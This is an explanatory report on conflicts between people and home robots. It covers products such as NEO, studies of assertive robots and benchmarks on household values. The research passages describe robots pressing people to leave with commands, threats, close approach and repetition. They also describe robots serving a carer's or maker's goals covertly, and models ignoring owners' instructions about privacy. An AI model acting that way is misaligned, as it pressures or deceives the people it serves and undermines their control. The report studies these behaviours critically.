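# Conflicts of interest between people and home robots, and how people can keep meaningful control

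## What is a home service robot, and how can its interests conflict with a person's?

A home robot is a service robot that does physical or social tasks in a private home, such as vacuuming, carrying things, folding towels or keeping someone company. The simplest ones follow a schedule. Newer ones choose more of their next steps themselves, which makes them more useful but also means they can get in someone's way.

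A common example in research on these conflicts is a person preparing food in the kitchen fifteen minutes before guests arrive. The robot comes in, says it would like to vacuum, and asks the person to move. Both jobs have the same deadline, but there isn't enough floor space to do them at the same time.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes an online experiment that presented this scene to 93 people. Later experiments on how people respond to an insistent robot have used the same scene. The researchers also ask whether it matters if the person in the kitchen ordered the cleaning herself. It probably matters a good deal. If she did, what she wants now conflicts with her own earlier instruction. If her husband or a daughter in another town ordered it, or the manufacturer set it as a default,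 the robot is carrying out someone else's wish.

### What counts as a home robot

The usual definitions come from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that moves itself or other objects with some degree of autonomy. A service robot is one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, and ISO's examples for personal use include serving, cleaning, cooking, grooming and physical support. Medical robots are a separate category. ISO classes a teleoperated manipulator, which a person steers remotely the whole time, as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it lacks the required autonomy. This exclusion is slightly awkward today, because companies sell humanoids that a remote employee drives for part of their working time.

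Four kinds of home robot come up again and again.

- The robot vacuum cleaner is the familiar one. Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul (2019), in *Responsible domestic robotics*, cite an industry count of more than 4.6 million domestic robots sold in 2016, made up of floor cleaners, lawn mowers, toys and the like.
- The mobile assistant is an arm on a moving base. Its technical name is "mobile manipulator", a term that appears in ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the standard.
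- The humanoid, in the same draft, has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human. The boundary is loose in practice. One of the robots in the Ulm experiment, TIAGo, has a wheeled base and an arm, and Babel and colleagues call it a humanoid.
- The care robot differs from the others by its purpose, and it can have almost any shape. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry a person. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, separate socially assistive from physically assistive machines, and they warn that such devices often drift between medical-device rules and non-medical standards.

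ISO is moving towards the broader label "service robot". Its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft awaiting approval, will replace the 2014 standard on personal care robots and covers both personal and commercial use.

### Robot autonomy and personal autonomy

ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It comes in degrees. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Service robots*, describes a range from partial autonomy, where the robot still interacts with a person, to full autonomy, where nobody intervenes. With the operating modes from ISO's draft, the scale for a home robot looks roughly like this:

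1. Under manual control, a person directs the robot's movements.
2. Under teleoperation, a person does so in real time from somewhere else. That person may be the user with a phone, or a company's employee.
3. In semi-autonomous operation, the robot's program and the person's inputs shape the motion together.
4. In autonomous operation, the robot completes an assigned job without direct intervention.
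5. Some robots also start jobs that nobody has just requested.

The last step isn't in ISO's modes, but it seems worth adding for a home. A robot that vacuums alone after someone says "vacuum now" surprises nobody, whereas the robot in the kitchen scene chose for itself when to act.

The problem of control already arises in the middle of the scale. ISO notes that in semi-autonomous operation, the person's steering can overrule the program, or the program can overrule the person's steering, for example to avoid a collision. Most people would want the robot to brake before it hits a toddler, even if the person is steering it forward. It is much less obvious when else the program should overrule the person.

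Giving a robot more autonomy can increase or reduce a person's autonomy, which is their ability to run their own life by their own decisions. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch give examples in both directions. Robots for blind people could increase their users' autonomy, and feeding robots could give people more privacy at mealtimes, but collecting the sensitive data a care robot needs in order to help may infringe its user's privacy and autonomy. A robot that brings water to someone who cannot get up extends what she can do if she decides when she is thirsty. If the robot instead decides when she ought to drink, and keeps returning until she does, it has more autonomy and she may well have less.

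### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone says "clean the kitchen floor". A current general-purpose robot goes through something like the following steps.

1. Perception: cameras, distance sensors and touch sensors measure the room, while other sensors measure the position of the robot's own wheels and joints. Software combines these readings into a map, locates the robot on it, and labels what is there (table, chair, person).
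2. Task planning: the robot breaks the instruction into smaller tasks. The planner is often a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. It receives the camera picture, the instruction and usually a list of things the robot can do, and it returns the next step, such as "drive to the sink".
3. Trajectory planning: another program turns that step into a path, with timings, for the wheels and joints.
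4. Motor control: controllers drive the motors, compare the measured position with the planned one many times a second, and correct the difference.

The robot then looks again and repeats the loop. Not every robot works this way. A robot vacuum cleaner needs a map and a rule for covering the floor, but no language model. Some humanoid makers train a single network to handle more of the steps.

None of these four steps requires the robot to represent what a person in the kitchen is trying to do. ISO's draft vocabulary defines an obstacle as any static or moving object that obstructs the intended movement, which includes a cook who is in the robot's way. The robot will take into account that she is trying to finish making a meal only if its designers wrote a rule for that or its training happened to produce that behaviour.

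### What was on the market in late 2026

By October 2026, robot vacuum cleaners were working in ordinary homes, but there was little evidence that general-purpose robots were, despite many orders and announcements.

The robot closest to doing chores for paying customers is probably NEO, a 168-centimetre humanoid from 1X. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026, but cautions that these are company plans. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* ("Ironing, watering and cleaning"), from the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports that a factory in California is already building the robots and that customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether any household has received one.

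NEO is autonomous by default, but the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks alone, and 1X is blocking cooking entirely at the start. For an unfamiliar job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who can connect only after the owner gives them access. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head, and moves its body. Smartmania describes one of the first press trials, in which a person controlled all of the robot's movements. Fetching a bottle of water took more than a minute, folding one garment took two, and the robot nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. One early demonstration is weak evidence of how the finished product will perform, and it is still unclear how much of the work operators will do in ordinary use. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's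 hands have touch sensing and force control, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Better evidence of what a robot can do alone comes from Figure, a Californian competitor. In September 2026 the company published trials of its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Market Business News reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for an otherwise comparable model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These results come from the company itself and have not been peer reviewed. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the system as a research milestone, not yet a consumer product.

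The Chinese company UBTech is selling its U1 humanoids for "emotional companionship". China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) put pre-orders at more than 13,361 in July, with deliveries planned from September. The pre-orders suggest that many buyers are willing to try a companion robot, but they are weak evidence about daily life with one at home.

### Whose interests a robot serves

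A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't care whether the floor is clean. When Babel and colleagues write that service robots follow "their own task-related goals", this is reasonable shorthand for software that selects actions to reach a target set by a person or a company. Urquhart and colleagues quote a set of British principles for robotics under which robots are tools and the responsibility for their good behaviour must always lie with human beings. Asking about a robot's interests therefore means asking whose goals it is carrying out, and in a home these could belong to any of several people or companies.

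The person whose interests conflict with the robot's is most obviously the user, but it can also be someone else in the household. Urquhart and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes homes as "shared and contested places". They also summarise Mäkinen's 2016 study of 13 Finnish residents with home surveillance systems, who had to weigh feeling safe against feeling that they were spying on the people they lived with. A robot with cameras creates the same tension in each room it enters.

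Healthcare robots involve more parties. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch count caregivers, clinicians, insurers and robot makers as well as the direct user. A daughter who pays for the robot may want it to report her father's missed meals, while he may prefer that it didn't.

The maker also has an interest in the home that continues after the sale. According to Smartmania, each remote session with NEO also trains the AI model that runs the robot, and real homes are valuable for this because each is arranged differently. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 should expect to provide data from their homes, since the company cannot improve the robot without it. 1X adds that sharing is optional and that the robot works without it. Makers' interest in household data predates humanoid robots. Urquhart and colleagues cite a 2017 press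 report about the sale of floor plans from Roomba vacuum cleaners as an example of a business model that puts such data to a second use.

### Goal conflict and conflict of interest

A goal conflict is easy to confuse with a conflict of interest. In a goal conflict, the person's goal and the robot's current task cannot both be met at that moment. A conflict of interest is a clash between what is good for the person and what the robot is set to achieve, including goals that a carer, an owner or the maker gave it.

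The kitchen scene is a goal conflict, and perhaps nothing more. The host wants to cook, and she also wants a clean floor before the guests arrive. She and the robot disagree about whether it should clean during the next ten minutes. Telling it to come back when she has finished might settle the matter, if that leaves enough time before the guests arrive. If the robot were cleaning at that hour because its maker wants recordings of busy kitchens, the scene would look the same to her, but a ten-minute delay would no longer settle everything.

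A conflict of interest can also exist without a goal conflict. For example, a robot can vacuum an empty room without getting in anyone's way, but also send its manufacturer a floor plan that the owner would rather have kept private.

Researchers often blur the distinction between goal conflicts and conflicts of interest. The Ulm group's later work uses "conflicts of interest" between humans and robots mostly to mean goal conflicts, and its test case is again a person and a robot who need the same patch of kitchen floor. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People notice a goal conflict when it happens and can respond on the spot. A conflict of interest may have no visible signs, and protecting against it can make the robot less useful. For instance, NEO's owners can mark a bathroom as off limits, but Smartmania observes that the robot will then not clean it either. 1X also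 promises to blur people in the operator's view, but the operator could still read letters left on the table.

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop a system. On NEO, for example, operators need the owner's permission, and light rings on the robot's head change colour while an operator is connected.

Meaningful human control is more demanding, because it requires that the system's behavior respond to human reasons and that a person can fairly bear responsibility for what it does. A robot with a working stop button could still fall short if the only person able to press it doesn't know what the robot is about to do or on whose behalf.

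## How do disagreements between people and home robots arise?

Most disagreements between a person and a home robot start because the two need the same space, they rank the jobs differently, the instruction was unclear or is out of date, someone changes the scene while the robot is working, or two things that people value require different actions. Often several of these causes are present at once. The kitchen scene involves a shared space and different priorities, and also an outdated instruction if the host scheduled the cleaning herself last week.

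Separating the causes is still useful because a robot can detect some of them much more easily than others. For example, a distance sensor can detect that a person is standing in the way, but not that she has changed her mind.

### Competition for space

A robot plans its path through the floor space that is free at that moment. When a person steps into the path, the robot has to wait, go around them or ask them to move, so its designers need a rule for who gives way. A robot that stops in a narrow hallway blocks it, so stopping isn't always a neutral choice.

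*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey of 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about how a home robot should behave in imagined scenes. In one scene, a robot that has learned to keep to the right meets a person coming down the hallway on the same side. Participants rated each possible response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both groups wanted the robot to give way, even though the person was on the wrong side. Keeping right averaged 2.65 among the Americans and 3.34 among the Chinese, and both groups rated it even lower if the person was elderly or disabled. These are opinions about an imagined robot, but they are fairly clear, and a designer could reasonably make giving way the default in hallways.

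People and robots can also need the same sink, worktop or chair. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there. The robot could wait, find another sink, ask its user for help, or tell the person to leave. Many of these conflicts resolve themselves, because someone who is in the way when the robot is across the room may have moved by the time it arrives. *COMMET* therefore counts a conflict only when the person or object is within about a metre of the robot.

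### Competing priorities

Two jobs can conflict even when there is plenty of room. If a father asks a robot to do the laundry and his son asks for help finding his football boots, the robot has to do one of them first. The planner described earlier turns an instruction into steps, but it doesn't account for how much each job matters to each person. It may take the requests in order of arrival, or in the order its language model rates as most plausible.

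Current AI models seem to handle competing requests from several people poorly. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models in 750 scored episodes spread over six simulated weeks of household life. In each episode, a model controls a robot, and simulated residents talk to it and react to what it does. All the frontier models had their lowest success rates in the set of episodes that involve several people at once, especially where they had to reconcile competing requests.

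There is reason for some caution about this result because all five researchers are affiliated with a company, LUDO Robotics, and the models they tested included one they had trained themselves. A more basic limitation is that they designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. This makes scoring possible, but it leaves out cases where two residents want incompatible things and both have a decent claim. If models struggle when there is a right answer, they will probably not do better in these cases.

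Sometimes one person's request conflicts with another person's rights. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) demonstrates a Baxter robot clearing a workspace. When it tries to throw away a red object, the user tells it that the object is hers. The robot then leaves the other red objects alone because it infers that they are also hers. Later, a second person orders it to throw away an object that its records list as the first user's, and the robot refuses and apologises.

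The underlying conflict is between the second person and the first user, who may not be in the room, although to the second person it looks like a disagreement with a robot. The guess about colour was correct in the demonstration, but colour would be a poor guide in most homes, where two people can easily own red mugs. A few filmed scenes show only that such a refusal is possible.

### Ambiguous and outdated instructions

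People leave a lot out when they talk to each other and to robots. Kim and colleagues describe a resident who is tying their shoes by the door and remarks that it's raining. The robot should perhaps bring a rain jacket if the resident cycles to work, but there may be nothing to bring if they drive. The remark is the same either way, so the robot's model has to fill the gap from memory or guess based on its training data. If it guesses wrong, the robot confidently does something the resident didn't want.

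A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants can ask. In one scenario from the survey by Li, Milani and colleagues, a robot ordering groceries online doesn't know how the owner wants to pay, and can either ask or check the purchase history. Both American and Chinese participants preferred it to ask, although the Chinese participants were more comfortable with it checking the history (4.47 out of 7, against 3.72 for the Americans). Payment details are sensitive, though, and few people would want the same robot to ask every evening which cupboard the mugs go in.

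A clear instruction can also become outdated. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a trial in which families tried out a robot that gave reminders about their routines. When one family moved dinner to the patio for several nights, the robot had difficulty giving its reminders about phone use at meals. The instruction was still in place, but it assumed the family would eat in the usual spot, and they probably didn't think to tell the robot about the change. Five families also reported that the robot had trouble sensing the situation or who was present, which makes it even harder for the robot to notice that an old instruction no longer fits.

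Better memory will help with this, but maybe less than one would expect. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models were generally good at recalling facts from earlier in the week but worse at working out what other people believed. A robot might remember that dinner is now at eight but not realise that someone who was out when the others agreed on the change will still expect it at seven. The researchers also gave every model an accurate record of the week's earlier conversations, whereas a robot in a real home would have to build its own record from what it managed to hear.

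### People who change the scene while the robot works

Even when a robot has a clear and current instruction, the room may have changed since it made its plan. For example, someone may have taken the apple, closed the door or filled the dishwasher. COMMET is designed to detect such changes and respond as the user would prefer. It sorts them into four types, each with a fixed set of responses to choose from.

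| Type of conflict | Household example | Responses the robot can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| The target is missing | Someone has eaten the apple | Ask people nearby; find a similar object or spot; make a new plan; tell the user and wait |
| A person occupies the space or object | Someone is using the sink | Wait; talk to the person; find a similar object or spot; tell the user and wait |
| An object is in the wrong state | The bin is full or the door is closed | Ask people nearby; find a similar object or spot; make a new plan; tell the user and wait |
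| Another person addresses the robot | A child asks it to play | Ignore the request; pause and talk; switch to the new user or task; tell the user and wait |

Detection starts from four inputs: the current camera image, the user's task, the robot's current step, and a transcript of any background speech. The system first compares these with stored examples. It converts each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content, and measures how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

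Speech goes through its own comparison. If what someone says is close enough to a stored example of a person addressing a robot (a cosine above 0.88), the system concludes that another person wants its attention. For everything else it computes a combined score against each stored example and keeps the highest:

score = w × cos(task and step) + (1 − w) × cos(image)

The researchers tested values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 0.87 worked best. The match therefore depends mostly on what the robot is doing and only a little on what it sees, which is slightly surprising for a system meant to notice changes in a room. If the highest score reaches about 0.93, the robot uses the label of the matching stored example, which may be "normal". Otherwise, the system passes the case to a slower vision-language model that the researchers had trained further on their own data.

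That data came from people acting out the robot's point of view. The team collected 1,759 samples in seven homes and other indoor settings, and set aside 224 for testing.

| Detector | Correct overall | Correct when nothing was wrong | Correct when there was a conflict | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 5.01 |
| Comparison with stored examples only | 75.0% | 90.0% | 55.4% | 0.06 |
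| Further-trained model only (7 billion parameters) | 87.3% | 95.0% | 77.2% | 2.01 |
| COMMET with that model | 87.3% | 95.0% | 77.2% | 1.81 |

COMMET clearly beat GPT-4o, which is an old model by now. But the further-trained model on its own was exactly as accurate as the full system, so the elaborate first stage only saved a fifth of a second. The system also missed or mislabelled almost a quarter of the conflicts. When nothing was wrong, it made errors 5% of the time. A robot that checked continuously at this speed would raise a false alarm about every 36 seconds if the errors were independent, though they probably aren't, since neighbouring moments look alike. The researchers describe no separate data for tuning w and the thresholds, so these figures may slightly overstate the system's accuracy.

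Once the system detects a conflict, it chooses a response. For each of 20 example conflicts, five of each type, the user has already picked a preferred response and rated the urgency on a three-level scale. GPT-4o receives the five examples of the relevant type, summarises what the user tends to prefer, and selects a response from the menu. For a user who is usually in a hurry, the robot might tell people to leave the sink. Li, Peng and colleagues report no results for this half of the system, so it is unknown how often the choice matches what users want.

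The system learns the preferences of the user who assigned the task, but treats the person washing their hands only as an obstacle. The researchers call such conflicts "human-induced" because they assume people cause all of them, though someone who was using the sink before the robot arrived might reasonably disagree.

### Values that pull apart

Some disagreements would remain even if the robot understood the room and the instruction perfectly. Suppose water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop the floor before someone slips, or it could try to comfort her. Either action is sensible, and the choice depends on what one thinks matters more. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) use this scene in *ROBOT VALUES* to explain why testing whether robots complete their tasks isn't enough.

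People don't agree about such cases either. Li, Milani and colleagues' survey covered ten norms that might apply to a home robot: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obeying the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner's interests. In each scene, two or three of these norms conflicted. These are some of the average ratings, again out of 7.

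| Scene | What the robot could do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Someone asks for an opinion on an outfit | Judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Put it tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |

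Both groups agreed that the best response to the allergy was to discreetly tell only the host. Their other preferences differed enough that a single default would annoy many people in at least one of the countries. Culture may not explain all of the difference. The American participants were on average about ten years older than the Chinese ones, and both groups came from websites that pay people to fill in surveys. Details of the scene also mattered, with people more willing to let the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe.

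RobotValues is a dataset for testing which values the AI models inside robots favour. It contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions, about seven per scene, and almost all of it is synthetic. For each scene, Han and colleagues took the profile of a real respondent from a 64-country wave of the World Values Survey and added a room and a time of day. Language models then wrote a situation to fit, proposed actions that each put a different value first, and described how the people in the scene might react to each action. A language model extracted the value each action served from these invented reactions, and an image generator drew the scene as the robot would see it. Automatic filters and one researcher, who spent about 30 hours reviewing the images, removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

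The team then tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use. In one test, a model saw the picture, a description of the situation and the list of actions, and picked the action it considered most appropriate. It did this five times for each scene, with the actions in a different order each time. To turn the picks into a ranking of values, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry method, which also works for ranking chess players from the results of their games. Each pick counts as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the rejected ones. The method then looks for a strength p for every value such that

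probability that value A beats value B = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

fits the wins and losses as closely as possible. If safety had three times the strength of privacy, for example, a model would choose the safety action in about three out of four direct contests.

Safety and accommodation ranked high for all the models, while privacy and the security of sensitive information ranked low for many of them. Whether this is a fault depends on what people would have chosen, and the benchmark contains no human choices for comparison. In the bathroom scene above, the American participants also put safety ahead of privacy. The ranking shows only a tendency, and to call that tendency bad, one would need to know how often the models chose something trivial over privacy.

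A second test by Han and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who hopes to set a robot's priorities by instruction. The researchers asked models to pick the action that put a named value first. When the value matched what the models would have chosen anyway, they were right between 65% and 80% of the time. When it went against their default, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%, with an average of about 20%, roughly what random choice would give. An owner who tells such a robot to put her privacy first might see its behaviour change, but she couldn't count on it changing in the way she asked.

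The models often didn't recognise which value an action served, but this explains only part of the problem, because accuracy stayed between 16% and 29% even when they did. Training does seem to help. After the researchers trained one small model on their scenes, its accuracy on requests that went against its default rose from 18% to 78%. But the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, and the gain on a separate test outside robotics was much smaller, from 48% to 53.5%. The ten models are also small by current standards (two to eight billion parameters, where their names give a size), so larger models might follow such instructions better.

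Even after filtering, synthetic scenes can't show how often these dilemmas come up in real homes, because the generator was instructed to produce one every time. They also can't show what residents would want, because language models wrote the residents' reactions. Each scene is one picture and a paragraph of context, and the robot's action is a line of text on a list. A real robot would also have to notice that there was a choice to make, carry out the action without dropping anything, and deal with a person who didn't like it. The benchmark tests the narrower ability to choose an option that fits a stated value, but a robot that lacks this ability is unlikely to manage the rest.

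### Older people and their carers

In another scene from the survey by Li, Milani and colleagues, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and an investigator asks what happened. Participants preferred that the robot give evidence only if the owner told it to (5.40 out of 7). Always telling the truth came second at 4.71, and giving evidence only when it helped the owner scored 3.95. Participants were told to imagine that the robot was their own. People injured in the accident would probably have answered differently, and homes with several residents also include people who don't own the robot.

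The most detailed evidence on such conflicts comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project on robot companions for older people. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Each group consisted of older people aged 62 to 95, professional carers, or relatives and friends who were unpaid carers. All the groups discussed the same fictional characters.

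Louis, who is 75, plays online poker through his robot and has regular falls. He won't let the robot alert his family to them, since he can usually get up again. After one recent fall he couldn't, and he developed a bladder infection and needed more care from his daughters-in-law. His family would like to reprogram the robot to block the poker and report his falls.

Some older participants and family carers thought Louis's poker was his own business. The professionals usually agreed, as long as he had the mental capacity to decide. Some professionals also suspected that the children might be protecting their inheritance. It was older participants who defended the children's interest, because they thought the family would have to deal with the debts. As for his falls, some people in every type of group thought the carers' interests could legitimately count, since the carers did his laundry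 and sat with him when he was ill.

From this, Jenkins and Draper argue that carers' interests sometimes outweigh those of the older person. Their example sets a relatively trivial interest, such as gambling for leisure, against a carer's interest in not inheriting debt. The argument is weak in calling the gambling trivial, because deciding how to spend one's own money and evenings is a large part of personal autonomy. A carer who wants to reprogram the robot is also unlikely to be the best judge of how much poker matters to Louis. Jenkins and Draper's case seems stronger for the falls, where his choice had already created work for other people.

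Carers also disagree with each other. A relative might give an older person a drink to help them sleep, and a nurse might later have to treat the consequences. Having the robot report the drink to the nurse would favour her over the relative. Many participants thought professionals should make medical decisions, and several wanted Louis's sons, rather than his daughters-in-law, to make decisions about his life, even though both couples were looking after him. One professional carer worried that someone could program the robot "to turn against me". The older participants, whom the robot would monitor, were generally the most comfortable with monitoring, although a few called it unethical.

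The findings help identify possible conflicts, but focus groups can't measure how common these views are. The participants came largely from the project's existing panels, and they were discussing a story rather than living with a robot that might report their falls. The findings also reveal a problem for designers, because a robot that users can adjust will suit more people, but a domineering relative could adjust it too. Jenkins and Draper suggest that everyone involved should agree in advance on the terms of the robot's use.

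Other carers have wanted a robot to do more than send alerts. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a study by Moharana and colleagues of people looking after a relative with dementia. The carers found it painful to restrict someone they loved, and they wanted the robot to act as a neutral third party that would get the person to take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. Some imagined it speaking in the doctor's voice.

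An exhausted husband caring for someone with dementia may understandably want a robot to do the nagging. The robot then carries out his goal while hiding that the goal is his, so the person with dementia can't take the matter up with him. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz point out that illness can impair judgement, so leaving the patient in control isn't always feasible, and they would settle the balance of control case by case.

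Children can face this problem as well as older people. In the trial with reminder robots in *Designing Robots for Families*, a robot backed up one parent's message about family cooperation while she was making dinner. The parent was pleased, but from a child's point of view, the robot had sided with the adults.

### Who owns the robot

People's views about whom a robot should obey change with who paid for it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) presents a poll with 325 responses, published in February 2015 by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In the poll, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In a parallel case, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food.

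More than three quarters of respondents thought that the robot should comply at least some of the time when the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so when someone else did. Almost half of those who said it should always comply when the patient owned it said it should never comply when the patient didn't. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on ownership, respondents split evenly.

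This was an online poll, and the people who answered it were probably more interested in robot ethics than most, so the exact shares mean little. The inconsistency is more interesting. Emma's illness, her wishes and the drink are the same in both versions. If ownership changes the answer, then respondents were treating the robot partly as her property and partly as a member of the care team, depending on who had sent it. One of them wanted a robot that would refuse once or twice and then give in, and another wanted the patient and the doctor to program it together. (What a robot ought to do when it gets such an order is the subject of a later section.)

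Ownership of home robots is also becoming less clear. A hospital can send a robot home with a patient, a daughter can buy one for her father, and a household can pay a company monthly for one. In the last case, the company may have a stronger claim to ownership than the household.

### When the maker's interests differ from the user's

A maker influences the robot's behaviour even if the household owns it outright, because the maker chooses the default settings and decides which data the robot collects. The evidence of conflict between makers and users is weaker than it is for carers, because it consists mostly of press reports and company statements, which don't measure what users lost.

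The clearest cases concern data. Selling a Roomba's floor plans doesn't help clean the user's floor, so the company's interest is easy to separate from the user's. The interests are harder to separate in NEO's remote sessions, which do a job for the owner while supplying 1X with training data. The owner may eventually get a better robot, but she loses privacy now, and every customer gets the improvement whether or not they shared data. 1X's promise that sharing is optional reduces the conflict, provided that refusing stays easy and the robot works as well for owners who refuse.

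Sales can also create a conflict, most obviously with robots marketed for companionship. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz discuss the worry that people will form one-sided emotional bonds with robots, particularly if they use them for a long time or have a cognitive impairment. A company that earns money from such a bond has a reason to strengthen it, even when the user would be better off calling a friend. This incentive doesn't show that UBTech or any other maker has designed a robot to exploit its users.

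Conflicts with a robot's maker are harder for a user to notice than conflicts with carers. Louis knows that his family wants the robot to report his falls, and he can argue with them about it. He is much less likely to find out that a default setting sends recordings of his living room to a company, or that the model choosing his robot's actions tends to rank privacy low. That ranking may be unintended, but a maker that benefits from the recordings has less reason to correct it.

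## How do people react when a robot insists on its own task?

When a person and a robot both need the kitchen floor, the simplest solution is for the robot to give way. Survey respondents wanted a robot in a hallway to do the same. Some researchers worry that a robot that always gives way would be a poor helper, so they have tested what happens when a robot pleads, argues or orders people out. In their home scenarios, a polite request got perhaps half of the participants to move. Harsher demands worked no better, and in one study clearly worse.

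### The case for an assertive robot and the case against

Babel and colleagues take the idea of assertiveness from research on human negotiation, where it means standing up for one's own interests confidently and cooperatively, without threats. An assertive robot says what it needs and asks for it, while a submissive one only waits.

One argument for assertiveness is efficiency. In a busy household, a robot that stops for everyone may never finish cleaning a floor, leaving the work to the person who bought it to save time. Another argument is that a robot taught never to interrupt its owner might not raise the alarm in an emergency, such as when it detects smoke.

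The emergency argument supports a much narrower design than the efficiency argument. A robot could sound an alarm for smoke and still wait to vacuum. The efficiency argument is also weaker in a home than in a railway station, because the person who delays the robot is often the one who lives with the dirty floor. If she would rather finish cooking, that seems to be her choice.

The main argument against assertiveness is that it puts pressure on people in their own homes. A passer-by can walk away from a cleaning robot at a station, but someone who lives with a robot will meet it again tomorrow, and it doesn't get tired of asking. The pressure is probably worst for people who depend on the robot or find it hard to say no. There is also the problem that the robot may be insisting on somebody else's wish, such as a relative's or the maker's. (Whether a robot is ever justified in insisting is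 a question for a later section.)

### Fifteen ways to ask someone to leave the kitchen

Babel and colleagues ran two online studies. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, imagined putting luggage into a locker at a railway station while blocking a cleaner's way. In the second, 93 people with an average age of 38 imagined the kitchen scene. Participants watched short videos of robots driving towards the camera, from a small Roomba to humanoids, and then read descriptions of what the robot did. For comparison, the researchers also asked about human cleaners and household members.

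Each study tested fifteen strategies, including plain waiting. These are most of the kitchen strategies, with participants' typical rating of how pleasant or unpleasant each felt.

| Strategy | What the robot says or does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Says it would like to go on vacuuming, then waits | Neutral |
| Explanation | Says the kitchen won't be clean for the party otherwise | Neutral |
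| Appeal | Asks whether the person would be so kind as to leave | Good |
| Apology | Excuses the interruption, then says the person has to leave | Neutral |
| Humour | Promises to vacuum quickly and then join the party | Good |
| Plea for sympathy | Calls itself a poor robot that has to vacuum | Good |
| Small request, then a larger one | Asks the person to step aside, then to leave the kitchen | Neutral |
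| Presumptuous thanks | Thanks the person for leaving before they have agreed to | Neutral |
| Command | Orders the person out | Bad |
| Threat | Says it will go on strike unless the person leaves | Bad |
| Close approach | Drives up to within five centimetres of the person's feet | Bad |
| Repetition | Says three times that it would like to go on vacuuming | Very bad |

Participants had no strong feelings when the waiting robot said this sentence once, but when a robot said it three times, they disliked that more than anything else on the list. This matters for real products because repeating a prompt is the easiest form of insistence to program.

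After each description, participants said whether they would leave immediately, leave, leave once they had finished their own task, or not leave. The researchers counted only the first two answers as compliance. At home, 46% complied when the robot made a small request followed by a larger one, which was about average for the friendly strategies. Only 26% complied when it used presumptuous thanks, about as low as for the harsh strategies. Roughly 32 people judged each strategy, so the gap is only six or seven people, and some of it may be due to chance. The difference between the friendly and harsh strategies as groups was much clearer.

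At home, people most often preferred to finish what they were doing and then make room for the robot, so a low compliance figure doesn't mean that most people refused. With guests due in fifteen minutes, this could still leave the robot time to clean, and many people would consider it a good compromise.

Participants could also describe their own reaction. Nine said they would switch the robot off if it used one of the harsh strategies. Four said they would tell a friendlier robot to drive around them. The scenario's designers had left out this option, though a real robot would often have it.

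### The prediction that failed

The researchers had expected the harsh strategies to be unpopular but effective, because in human negotiation threats can force concessions from people who don't trust each other. The strategies were unpopular, but they were less effective than predicted in both studies. At the station, publicly praising the person for moving got 86% compliance, level with thanking and apologising, while drawing critical attention to them got 41%, about the same as the other harsh strategies.

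Even at home, most of the strategies got more people to move than waiting did, but the threat didn't. The paper contradicts itself about the command, listing it in one place among the strategies that worked better than waiting and in another among those that didn't. But its conclusion clearly recommends dropping both commands and threats from further research because they were neither effective nor accepted.

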